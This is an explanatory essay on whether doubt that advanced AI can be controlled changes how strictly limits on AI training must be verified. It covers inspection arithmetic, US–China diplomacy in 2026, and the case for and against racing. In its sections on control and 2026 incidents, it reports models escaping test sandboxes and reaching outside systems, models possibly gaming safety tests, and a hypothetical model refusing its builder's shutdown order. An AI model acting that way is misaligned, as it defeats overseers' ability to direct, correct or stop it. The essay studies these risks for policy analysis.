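# Whether doubt about controlling advanced AI changes how strictly AI training must be verified

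## Limits on AI training and how compliance is checked

An international agreement to limit AI training would commit states not to build certain AI systems, or to build them more slowly than they otherwise could. No such agreement is in force, but researchers and officials have begun to ask how one would work. Much of the discussion concerns verification, which is how one state could check that another was complying. Verification usually means letting foreigners see things a state would rather keep private, so the amount an agreement requires affects whether states will sign it. One proposal is that the amount needed depends on whether the builders of an advanced AI system could control it.

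### Training runs and what a limit would forbid

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to an input. In pre-training, developers start with random parameters and have computers adjust them repeatedly until the model predicts enormous quantities of text or other data well. In post-training, developers adjust the model further, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems correctly. A training run is the computation that produces a model in this way or adds to its abilities. "Compute" means both the chips used and the amount of calculation they perform.

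Some arithmetic shows why the chips have to be numerous. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for pre-training at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Take a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data:

6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations.

A leading AI chip of the 2023 generation performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, the run would take one chip about 7,000 years, or 30,000 chips about 87 days. Newer chips are faster, but developers have also wanted bigger runs. The chips are specialised because training consists largely of multiplications that can be done in parallel, and because thousands of chips must keep exchanging results at high speed to train a single model.

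A large training run requires physical infrastructure, and most proposals for limiting training start there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys how the United States and China might check each other's compliance. It recommends tracking chips and relying less on finding secret data centres. Few firms make advanced chips, so the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

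The easiest rule to write is a cap on size, which would forbid any training run above an agreed number of operations. But size is only a proxy for danger, and the relationship between the two changes as training methods improve. If researchers learn to get the same abilities from a third of the operations, the model in the example needs only 3 × 10^25 and falls below a cap it used to exceed. Some gains in ability also come after pre-training, and Scher and Thiergart accept that a future agreement may have to cover post-training and the running of finished models too.

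A cap on capability would target the danger directly by banning models that can, say, design a pathogen or carry out AI research unaided. Enforcing it would require testing the models, but the science of such tests is still young, and a test can reveal a forbidden ability only once a model has it. The most sweeping rule would halt all frontier development, meaning any work intended to produce systems more capable than the best existing ones. This would avoid arguments over where to set a numerical threshold, but it would also cover research on algorithms, which people can do with few chips and which leaves much less for an inspector to find.

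### Verification and its strictness

Verification is any process that gives one party more confidence that another is keeping an agreement, usually by detecting violations. Its strictness has four parts: how likely it is to detect a violation, how soon it does so, how wide a range of activity it covers, and how much access inspectors need.

Suppose a state has declared a data centre with 30,000 chips, and foreign inspectors visit for one day a year. The operators carry out the forbidden 87-day run from the example above. If the visit falls on a random day and the operators can erase the traces of a finished run, the inspectors have an 87 in 365 chance, or about 24 per cent, of arriving while it is under way. If the operators know the date of the visit, they can schedule the run around it, and the chance falls to roughly zero.

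If inspectors had records that nobody could alter, the probability of eventually detecting a violation at the site would be close to 100 per cent, but the wait from the start of a training run to the next visit would average six months. About three times in four, the run would finish before the visit. The other state would then learn that its rival already had the model, which is much less useful than learning that its rival was still training it. Inspectors or sealed instruments that monitored the site continuously might detect the run within days, when most of it remained and there was still time to demand that it stop.

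Neither arrangement covers a building that the state never declared. Six hidden sites with 5,000 chips each hold as many chips as the declared centre, and developers are getting better at spreading a single run over several places. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government intent on cheating would spread a run over hidden sites, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Monitoring 95 per cent of a country's chips perfectly does not give a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation if the remaining 5 per cent are enough for the run, because a cheater will use those.

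States resist verification because of the access it requires. Cameras at the doors can show that chips stay in the building, but not what the chips are calculating. To learn that, inspectors need records of the work and possibly the code, and companies and armed forces have strong reasons to hide both. In terms of access, a one-day visit with full use of the records can therefore be stricter than a year of camera monitoring.

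Better technology could ease the trade-off by confirming what chips are doing without exposing secrets. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed still needed years of research and development. Inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips at once, and Scher and Thiergart found that more access can often replace missing technology. If they are right, a state that wanted strict checks soon would have to ask for intrusive ones.

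### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Limits on AI development became a prominent public issue in September 2026, raised largely by the heads of the companies concerned. On 6 September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no laboratory had solved the alignment and monitoring of AI well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. Six days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on developers to improve their models more slowly and listed loss of control among the risks. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Amodei feared a swarm of rogue AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet within six to twelve months. The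 four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Amodei also ranked the agreements that governments might reach, from the most feasible to the hardest, and Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, set out the ranking:

- a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
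- shared testing of models before release, perhaps through a global standards body;
- a "speed limit" on models that can build improved versions of themselves;
- a general slowing or pause, under which governments substantially restrict the overall rate of development.

Amodei wrote of the speed limit that moving from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation between governments was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed with the call for pacing but said that pacing did not mean stopping.

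So far the companies have acted mainly on their own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on improving later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called this promise hopelessly small. A company can make such a promise without any foreign inspector. But in a passage that appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic wrote that a real pause would require laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

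Governments have moved less far. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The Washington meeting produced a standing dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Which incidents would justify using the channel, and what each side would have to tell the other, remained unclear, as Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, found no major breakthroughs, though analysts there saw value in the new working groups. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Researchers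 use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.)

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, was signed with Trump on 29 September. Earlier that month, Anthropic had committed to giving independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and OpenAI had said it would follow, as Huamani and Chan reported. Such voluntary steps may improve safety practice inside the United States, but they do not help China and the United States check each other.

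Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi, meeting Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes Trump telling Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's report of the meeting doesn't mention this agreement. The agreement Bessent described concerns the use of AI, so a state could comply fully and still train whatever it liked. In the same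 week, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Such export controls are an attempt to limit a rival's training without its consent.

As of early December 2026, no binding international limit on AI training exists. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the September Trump–Xi summit had brought "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Domestic rules such as the European Union's AI Act include compute thresholds, but these determine which models carry extra duties and do not limit the size of a training run. The most direct work on how a US–Chinese agreement might be checked comes from outside government. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by a group of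 experts that included American and Chinese researchers, examines how each country could test the other's safety commitments.

### The argument from control

If states agreed to limit AI training, how strictly would they have to verify compliance, and would the answer change if they doubted that anyone could control the resulting systems? Here, a system is controllable if its builder can reliably direct, correct and stop it.

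Scher and Thiergart begin from the expectation that some parties will see a strategic benefit in breaking an agreement, and they conclude that strong verification is crucial. The argument from control puts pressure on that starting point. It has three premises:

1. Control determines strategic value. What an advanced AI system adds to a state's power or security, relative to its rivals, depends on whether the state can make the system do what it wants. A weapon that may turn on its owner is a poor weapon.
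2. Strategic value determines the temptation to cheat, which is what a state expects to gain from an undetected violation, compared with complying. A state gains little by secretly building something of little use to it.
3. The temptation to cheat determines how strict verification must be. Where cheating would bring a great prize, even a small chance of escaping detection may be worth taking, and checks have to be nearly airtight. Where the prize is small or negative, a modest chance of exposure is enough to deter, and so is plain self-interest.

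If all the relevant states believed that advanced AI could not be controlled, something like yearly inspections might be enough for an agreement that would otherwise need continuous monitoring. People who find this plausible can point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force for half a century without an inspection system.

The conclusion needs all three premises, and all three are about what governments believe. A government that wrongly thinks it can control a dangerous system is as tempted to build it as one that is right. When its rivals decide how closely to watch it, they have to guess whether it thinks it can control such a system, and how firmly it believes this.

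## What it means to doubt that advanced AI can be controlled

An advanced AI system is controllable if its builder can reliably direct, correct and stop it. Directing a system means giving it a task and having it do that task within the limits its builder set. Correcting it means changing how it behaves, for instance by retraining it, and having the change last. Stopping it means ending what it is doing, wherever copies of it are running, before it does irreversible harm. A government needs to know what control consists of before it can guess whether a rival thinks it can control such a system.

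Much of the possible disagreement is over what "reliably" means. A system that obeys in ordinary use may behave differently in a situation its builder never tested, or when evading its builder's control would help it finish a task. Reliable control has to hold in those situations too, and it has to last. Suppose a builder runs a 1 per cent risk each month of losing control of a system. The chance of keeping control for three years is 0.99^36, or about 70 per cent, so the chance of losing it is about 30 per cent. Cutting the monthly risk to 0.1 per cent brings the three-year risk down to about 3.5 per cent. Two officials could accept the same monthly figure and still disagree about whether the system is controllable, because one is thinking of a single operation and the other of a permanent deployment.

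Control also depends on who builds the AI. A careful laboratory might control a model that a hurried one could not, so a government can believe that it would keep control but its rival would not.

### Four properties often confused with control

A reliable system, in the everyday sense, makes few errors. A chatbot that gets one sum in ten wrong, but stops when told to and improves when retrained, is unreliable but controllable. An agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself) might finish nearly every job while ignoring the limits on how it may do so. A general watching a demonstration might well prefer the agent because it fails less often.

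A secure model is one that outsiders cannot steal. If someone steals a controllable model, the advantage passes to the thief, but the model is no harder to control. A model that cannot be stolen may still resist its builder's corrections. Developers treat security and control as separate jobs. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve both the security of the model's parameters and its alignment. The two problems overlap if a model copies itself to an outside machine, because the model has then leaked and its builder can no longer be sure of stopping it.

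Safety from misuse concerns what people do with a system. A perfectly controllable model will help its owner make a pathogen if the owner orders it to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists misuse, authoritarian lock-in and war between great powers as dangers distinct from loss of control. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that Altman made a similar division, between losing control of alignment and concentrating too much power. A model can also be safe from misuse without being controllable. If developers trained it to refuse harmful requests from anyone, it might class its own builder's shutdown order as harmful and refuse it.

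Alignment is the property closest to control. An aligned system pursues the same goals as its builder. A system could share a general's aim of ending a war quickly, rate its own plan above the general's, and carry it out over the general's objections. It would be aligned, but the general would not control it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, discussed a version of this problem in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), writing that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Conversely, a badly aligned model may be controllable for as long as its builder watches it closely and gives it few permissions.

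Fear that AI will be misused is different from doubt that it can be controlled. A minister who fears that a rival will use AI to cripple the power grid is assuming that the rival can make the AI do it. Official alarm about AI is therefore weak evidence of doubt about control, and may even be evidence of confidence in it.

### Kinds of doubt

People who say that AI is uncontrollable may mean the models of 2026 or superintelligence. Developers can test current models, but judgements about superintelligence extrapolate from weaker systems because nobody can test it yet. Those judgements can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. A model may behave well today only because it lacks the ability to do serious harm, in which case its record offers less reassurance about each more capable successor. Bad behaviour today may come from an ordinary flaw that engineers will fix. For an agreement on training,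 the relevant question is whether anyone could control the system a cheater would build next, which may be much closer to today's models than to superintelligence.

Doubt can also range from uncertainty to conviction. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, are convinced that building superintelligence in the near term would by default lead to loss of control, probably ending in human extinction. They do not call the problem insoluble, however. They want a halt to last until researchers have justified confidence that work can resume, which they think might take decades. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes something closer to uncertainty. Cotra argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training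 has simply taught models to game the tests that companies report.

A government that shared Barnett and Scher's conviction would see little point in building such a system soon, while one that shared Cotra's uncertainty might wait, fund research or take the risk of building it. A single encouraging result could change the uncertain government's mind, so an agreement based on uncertainty would need a way to handle such results.

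Governments can share a doubt without its being common knowledge. A belief is common knowledge among a group if everyone holds it, everyone knows that everyone holds it, everyone knows that too, and so on. Suppose the leaders in Washington and Beijing have each privately concluded that superintelligence is uncontrollable, but have said publicly only that humans must stay in control. A government confident that it could control superintelligence would say the same. If each side sees a one in four chance that the other is confident, each may demand inspections in case the other is tempted to build superintelligence, even though neither is.

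Shared evidence could close that gap, but developers keep much of it secret. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data on how much AI was speeding up AI research. The pace of research matters for control because faster progress leaves less time to test each model. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Even with the full data, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. A foreign government sees only the published version, so it has less evidence to judge by.

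Governments can't simply take each other's word that AI is uncontrollable, though the claim is easier to believe when the government making it loses something by doing so. A state that wanted its rival to slow down would make the claim whether or not it believed it. Beijing took the American warnings of September in roughly this way. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a Bloomberg column (Thorbecke, 2026), reports that Chinese officials dismissed some of them as "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

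### Three cases of belief

Suppose each government puts a probability on its being able to control the most advanced system it could build. Three cases cover the possibilities:

- **Shared confidence.** All the relevant states think advanced AI controllable. Each puts the probability at, say, more than 90 per cent.
- **Mixed beliefs.** The states differ or are unsure. One may be confident and another doubtful, or all of them may be near 50 per cent.
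- **Shared disbelief.** All the relevant states think advanced AI uncontrollable, and each puts the probability below, say, 10 per cent.

The cut-offs are arbitrary, but any sensible choice leaves most combinations of beliefs mixed. On a square whose sides represent two states' probabilities, shared confidence and shared disbelief each occupy a corner with 1 per cent of the area, and the other 98 per cent is mixed. Real governments' beliefs are not randomly distributed, because reading much of the same evidence pulls them together. Adding more states makes unanimity harder, since a single confident government is enough to end shared disbelief. If each of five capable states had an independent 90 per cent chance of disbelieving, all five would disbelieve only 59 per cent of the time.

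The argument from control depends on what governments believe about control, because a government decides whether to cheat before it has the system. A government that wrongly thinks its engineers can control the system will start a secret training run and discover the mistake afterwards. If control is quite feasible but every government thinks otherwise, no government will start a run, even though a run could benefit it, and light checks are enough until one finds out. Whether control is actually feasible determines how much damage a violation would do, but it influences the decision to cheat only through the evidence that reaches the people deciding.

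The views that matter are those of the people who could authorise a secret training run, who may be few. A regulator, a general and the head of a laboratory can disagree about whether advanced AI can be controlled. Published frameworks and speeches are an imperfect guide to what the people with that authority believe.

### Tests and incidents in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is probably the most detailed public argument that current models are under control. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It considered severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour very unlikely, and thought it was somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm even if such misalignment occurred. It also acknowledged that it could be wrong, since capabilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grew, and models might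 recognise tests more often than the company believed.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the argument. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

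Limited capability is a good reason to be calm about the models of July 2026, but not about their successors. There are signs that the margin of safety is shrinking. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much more access, METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

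Several developers' agents have escaped the environments meant to contain them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left the connection live. Anthropic had also deliberately switched off some of the safeguards that its released models have. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents, which dated from January. Anthropic found that incident by scanning more transcripts, which it had identified in August while gathering material for METR. A second search covered 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

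The incidents involved models from both American and Chinese companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training environment. The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute in August. Chinese officials therefore have a domestic example to consider as well as the American ones.

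These were mainly failures of direction, because the models did things their builders had not meant them to do. The failures provide less evidence about stopping, and OpenAI successfully paused its own work. Anthropic's delay in finding the January incident is more worrying for correction, since nobody can correct behaviour they haven't noticed.

### What developers and researchers expect

Cotra reports that a number of researchers and industry leaders now think the risk of humanity losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing development soon. If training has taught models to game the tests, a possibility Cotra leaves open, then correcting them with further training is also suspect, because it may only make them better at looking obedient. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher had already written that the field was on track to build superintelligence with no robust means of steering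 or controlling it. Someone could accept this as a description of current knowledge and still expect researchers to learn how to control superintelligence in time.

Many of the people building these systems expect to be able to control them, and they have serious reasons. First, engineers could identify the causes of the failures so far. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the company's incidents on poor operational security and on two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults before and had begun to change its practices within a month. Second, AI can help with supervision. In the larger of Anthropic's two searches, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, far too many for people to read.

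Builders may also be able to approach superintelligence in steps, controlling the next model with methods that worked on the last one, then going no further until they have better methods. The OpenAI post proposes something like this. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, as Constantin reported, but they also want limits that loosen as safety methods improve, and would require a developer to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They still call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Their confidence is conditional, and OpenAI's pause in September, which the company says hurt it competitively, gives some reason to take the conditions seriously.

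The step-by-step argument fails if abilities jump between one model and the next, a possibility Anthropic lists among the limitations of its risk assessment. It also depends on developers taking the time each step needs. A government running a secret project in violation of an agreement would probably be in a hurry and might have fewer safety researchers. Someone who expects careful, open development to stay under control could reasonably be less confident about a covert programme.

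People still disagree mainly about how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, observes that Anthropic looks very good to people who think its approaches can solve the problems, while people who think the problems go well beyond those approaches see grim prospects whichever developer leads. The incidents of 2026 do not settle the disagreement, because both groups expected some failures at this stage. Even two leaders of one company can differ. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman agree that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but disagree about the risks and safeguards.

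### What Washington and Beijing say

China has addressed this risk more explicitly. The Straits Times traces the idea of losing control to a safety framework published in September 2024 under the guidance of China's cyberspace regulator. The framework said that nobody could rule out a future AI that acquired resources, copied itself and competed with humans for control. A 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". According to Thorbecke, a newer framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

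In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a starker warning in an essay on a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the China analyst Matt Sheehan's view that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on existential risk. The post also notes that the essay does not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

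None of this amounts to disbelief that advanced AI can be controlled. The phrase "could not be ruled out" expresses uncertainty, and a principle of preventing loss of control assumes that prevention is possible. In guidelines issued in May, the regulator and other bodies told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, which treats control as an engineering task. Some of the official alarm is about misuse. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned about the danger that advanced American models pose to China's critical infrastructure. Chinese companies seem to jacquesthibs to be taking human-level AI increasingly seriously, but not superintelligence. If so, they may have no settled view on whether anyone could control superintelligence.

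American statements are less detailed and less consistent. Trump has said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", and announced on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". A day earlier he had told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed robust regulation, and a Straits Times headline described him as brushing off "AI doomsaying" to guard America's lead over China. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described shows that both governments want humans in charge of the use of force, but not whether either thinks this will be hard to arrange. Washington's export controls are also ambiguous, since a government might deny a rival chips because it thinks advanced AI is very valuable or because it thinks the rival would lose control of it.

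On this evidence, the United States and China hold mixed beliefs: both acknowledge that control might fail but do not act as if failure were certain. Shared disbelief can be ruled out with fair confidence, since both governments are still promoting the technology and neither has said that superintelligence is beyond control. Shared confidence is harder to rule out, because leaders on both sides may privately expect their engineers to solve the problem of control, and their public warnings would be much the same if they did. The mixed category is also so broad that it does not show which government is more doubtful, or by how much. The public record is too thin to settle that, and neither government can see the other's classified assessments, which might settle it.

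## How control determines the strategic value of AI

If the first premise of the argument from control is right, a government that doubts it could control advanced AI should see little strategic value in building it. Some people who take the problem of control seriously still want their own country to build superintelligence before anyone else does. Their case depends on that premise, even though their position looks like evidence against it.

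### The case for racing

Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, one large enough to defeat or coerce any rival, even a nuclear-armed one. The advantage would come mainly from research. A state with billions of automated scientists, each smarter than the best human, might make a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade.

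Aschenbrenner illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over the world's fourth-largest army. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. If research ran at ten times its normal pace, a state two or three years ahead would have a lead of that size. He argues that nuclear weapons would not restore the balance, because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

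Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), who are OpenAI staff, make a similar calculation in *AI and International Security*. They suppose that by 2030 AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold. The United States is planning twelve new Columbia-class nuclear submarines, whose value as a deterrent depends on being hard to find. Before the last submarine was first deployed, the science of detection would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and none of the national security experts they interviewed felt able to predict what AI would do. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told them that the military impact would depend mainly on how well armed forces absorbed the technology.

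The idea of an AI race has reached the US government. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project in 2024, and that Donald Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Aschenbrenner called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind could leave it behind permanently, and so would be too tempted to break out of a treaty.

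### The assumption of control

Aschenbrenner wrote of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". This is true only if those who have it also control it. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* similarly considers the possibility of a "wonder weapon" that could outwit any enemy system, and quotes a comparison between a nation in "sole possession" of superintelligence and the conquistadors. The comparison holds only if the nation can direct its superintelligence as the conquistadors directed their guns.

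Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make the assumption explicit. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field.) They reconstruct the case for racing as four claims:

- someone can build AGI soon;
- a state that successfully controls AGI, while its competitors do not, gains a decisive advantage;
- a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage;
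- some other state is racing already, or probably will.

Barnett and Scher also distinguish avoiding loss of control from turning superior AI into a decisive advantage, which talk of "having" AI conflates. They list these as separate tasks that an American national project would have to complete to succeed.

Aschenbrenner's companion essay, *Superalignment*, describes reliable control of AI much smarter than humans as an unsolved but solvable problem. Its plan is to use improved versions of existing methods to align somewhat superhuman systems, then use those systems to automate the remaining research. Without a solution, Aschenbrenner saw no particular reason to expect superintelligent systems to keep obeying humans in the long run. The value that the military argument assigns to superintelligence therefore depends on this research succeeding. If it fails, the billions of automated scientists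 still exist, but the state that built them can't count on them to work for it.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind racing for the sake of argument. They suppose that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They argue that under these assumptions a race would threaten even the winner, through war, extreme concentration of power at home and loss of control.

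An AI system able to defeat any superpower's military could also defeat its owner's. Much of its military usefulness would come from acting autonomously, so its operators, unlike those of a nuclear weapon, could not count on approving each action. If control failed, the state would be vulnerable to the system it had built for use against its rivals.

Second, a decisive lead requires very rapid progress. If AI improved gradually, rivals would see where a project was heading and have time to catch up or interfere. The leader's system must also be able to beat other advanced AI systems, even if they work together. Katzke and Futerman think such a gap would most likely open if AI automated AI research, with each generation speeding up work on the next. But control methods that work on one generation may fail on a far more capable one, and developers would have very little time to find replacements.

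Third, racing makes the shortage of time worse. Competitors move people and money from control research to capabilities, and may choose quicker but more dangerous ways to build the system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to work with the AI at each level of capability before a more capable system replaces it. Researchers should therefore expect to have made less progress on safety by the time they reach any given level.

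Katzke and Futerman claim that loss of control is much more likely if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage than if it does not, but they take no position on how likely it is. A rise in risk from 1 to 5 per cent would fit that claim, and a state might accept 5 per cent. When they sum up the argument, they call the probability of losing control "high", which is more than the three steps establish. Someone who thinks control is easy can accept every step and still want to race.

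Aschenbrenner shares much of their fear and proposes a longer lead, because the leader might have to stop for six months at the most dangerous stage to work on safety. A country two years ahead could do that and still lead by 18 months, but a country two months ahead would end up four months behind. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could keep a comfortable lead safely. A rival that saw itself losing would have reason to steal the model or attack the project, and a rival that still expected to win would be too close for the leader to slow down. Theft is a realistic prospect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that observers generally put AI companies at security level two or three out of five, and only level five would withstand a well-resourced state's highest-priority operations.

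AI may not give any state a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state whose AI had reached level 30 on some scale might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If these doubts are right, states have less reason to race, and the Manhattan Trap is less dangerous because a system that cannot defeat a superpower is a smaller threat to its owner.

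### How value rises and falls with capability

A state can gain a great deal from AI without building superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thought a decisive advantage didn't require "godlike" advances, and in the submarine example AI only has to speed up research. Someone who is convinced that superintelligence is uncontrollable may still want every less powerful system. If "advanced AI" covers all these systems, most of its strategic value remains despite doubt about controlling the most powerful ones.

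One way to handle this objection is to treat a system's value as changing with its capability. While control is secure, a more capable system is worth more. Beyond some point control becomes doubtful, and each further gain in capability makes failure more likely and more damaging. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a similar picture from Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer has a safety range, the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the level it has reached. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range.

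Let *p* be the chance of keeping control, *V* the gain if control holds and *L* the loss if it fails. The expected value of a system is then

*p* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

The table applies this formula to five levels of capability, using invented figures. In this example, two governments agree about the gains and losses but not about the chance of control.

| Level | Gain if control holds | Loss if control fails | Doubtful government: chance of control | Doubtful government: expected value | Confident government: chance of control | Confident government: expected value |
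|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 99% | 10 | 99% | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 97% | 28 | 99% | 29 |
| 3 | 80 | 150 | 90% | 57 | 98% | 75 |
| 4 | 150 | 500 | 70% | −45 | 95% | 118 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 40% | −520 | 90% | 80 |

Value peaks at level 3 for the doubtful government and at level 4 for the confident one. Both find that the best system to own is close to the point where control starts to fail, and neither wants level 5. If the doubtful government's estimates are correct, the confident government will build a level 4 system expecting a gain of 118 but face an expected loss of 45.

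Several pressures push states towards the point where they could lose control of AI, and one is that the last safe advances may be the most valuable. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, explain that if AI begins to speed up its own progress, the advantage from a lead grows faster than the lead itself. In their example, AI that is 5 per cent better than a rival's brings perhaps 5 per cent more military or economic advantage, but AI that is 10 per cent better brings 20 per cent more. They use this to argue that evenly matched rivals have little to gain from racing, and they don't discuss control. But Katzke and Futerman consider this self-accelerating progress the most dangerous for control, so the rewards may be rising fastest just as control becomes doubtful.

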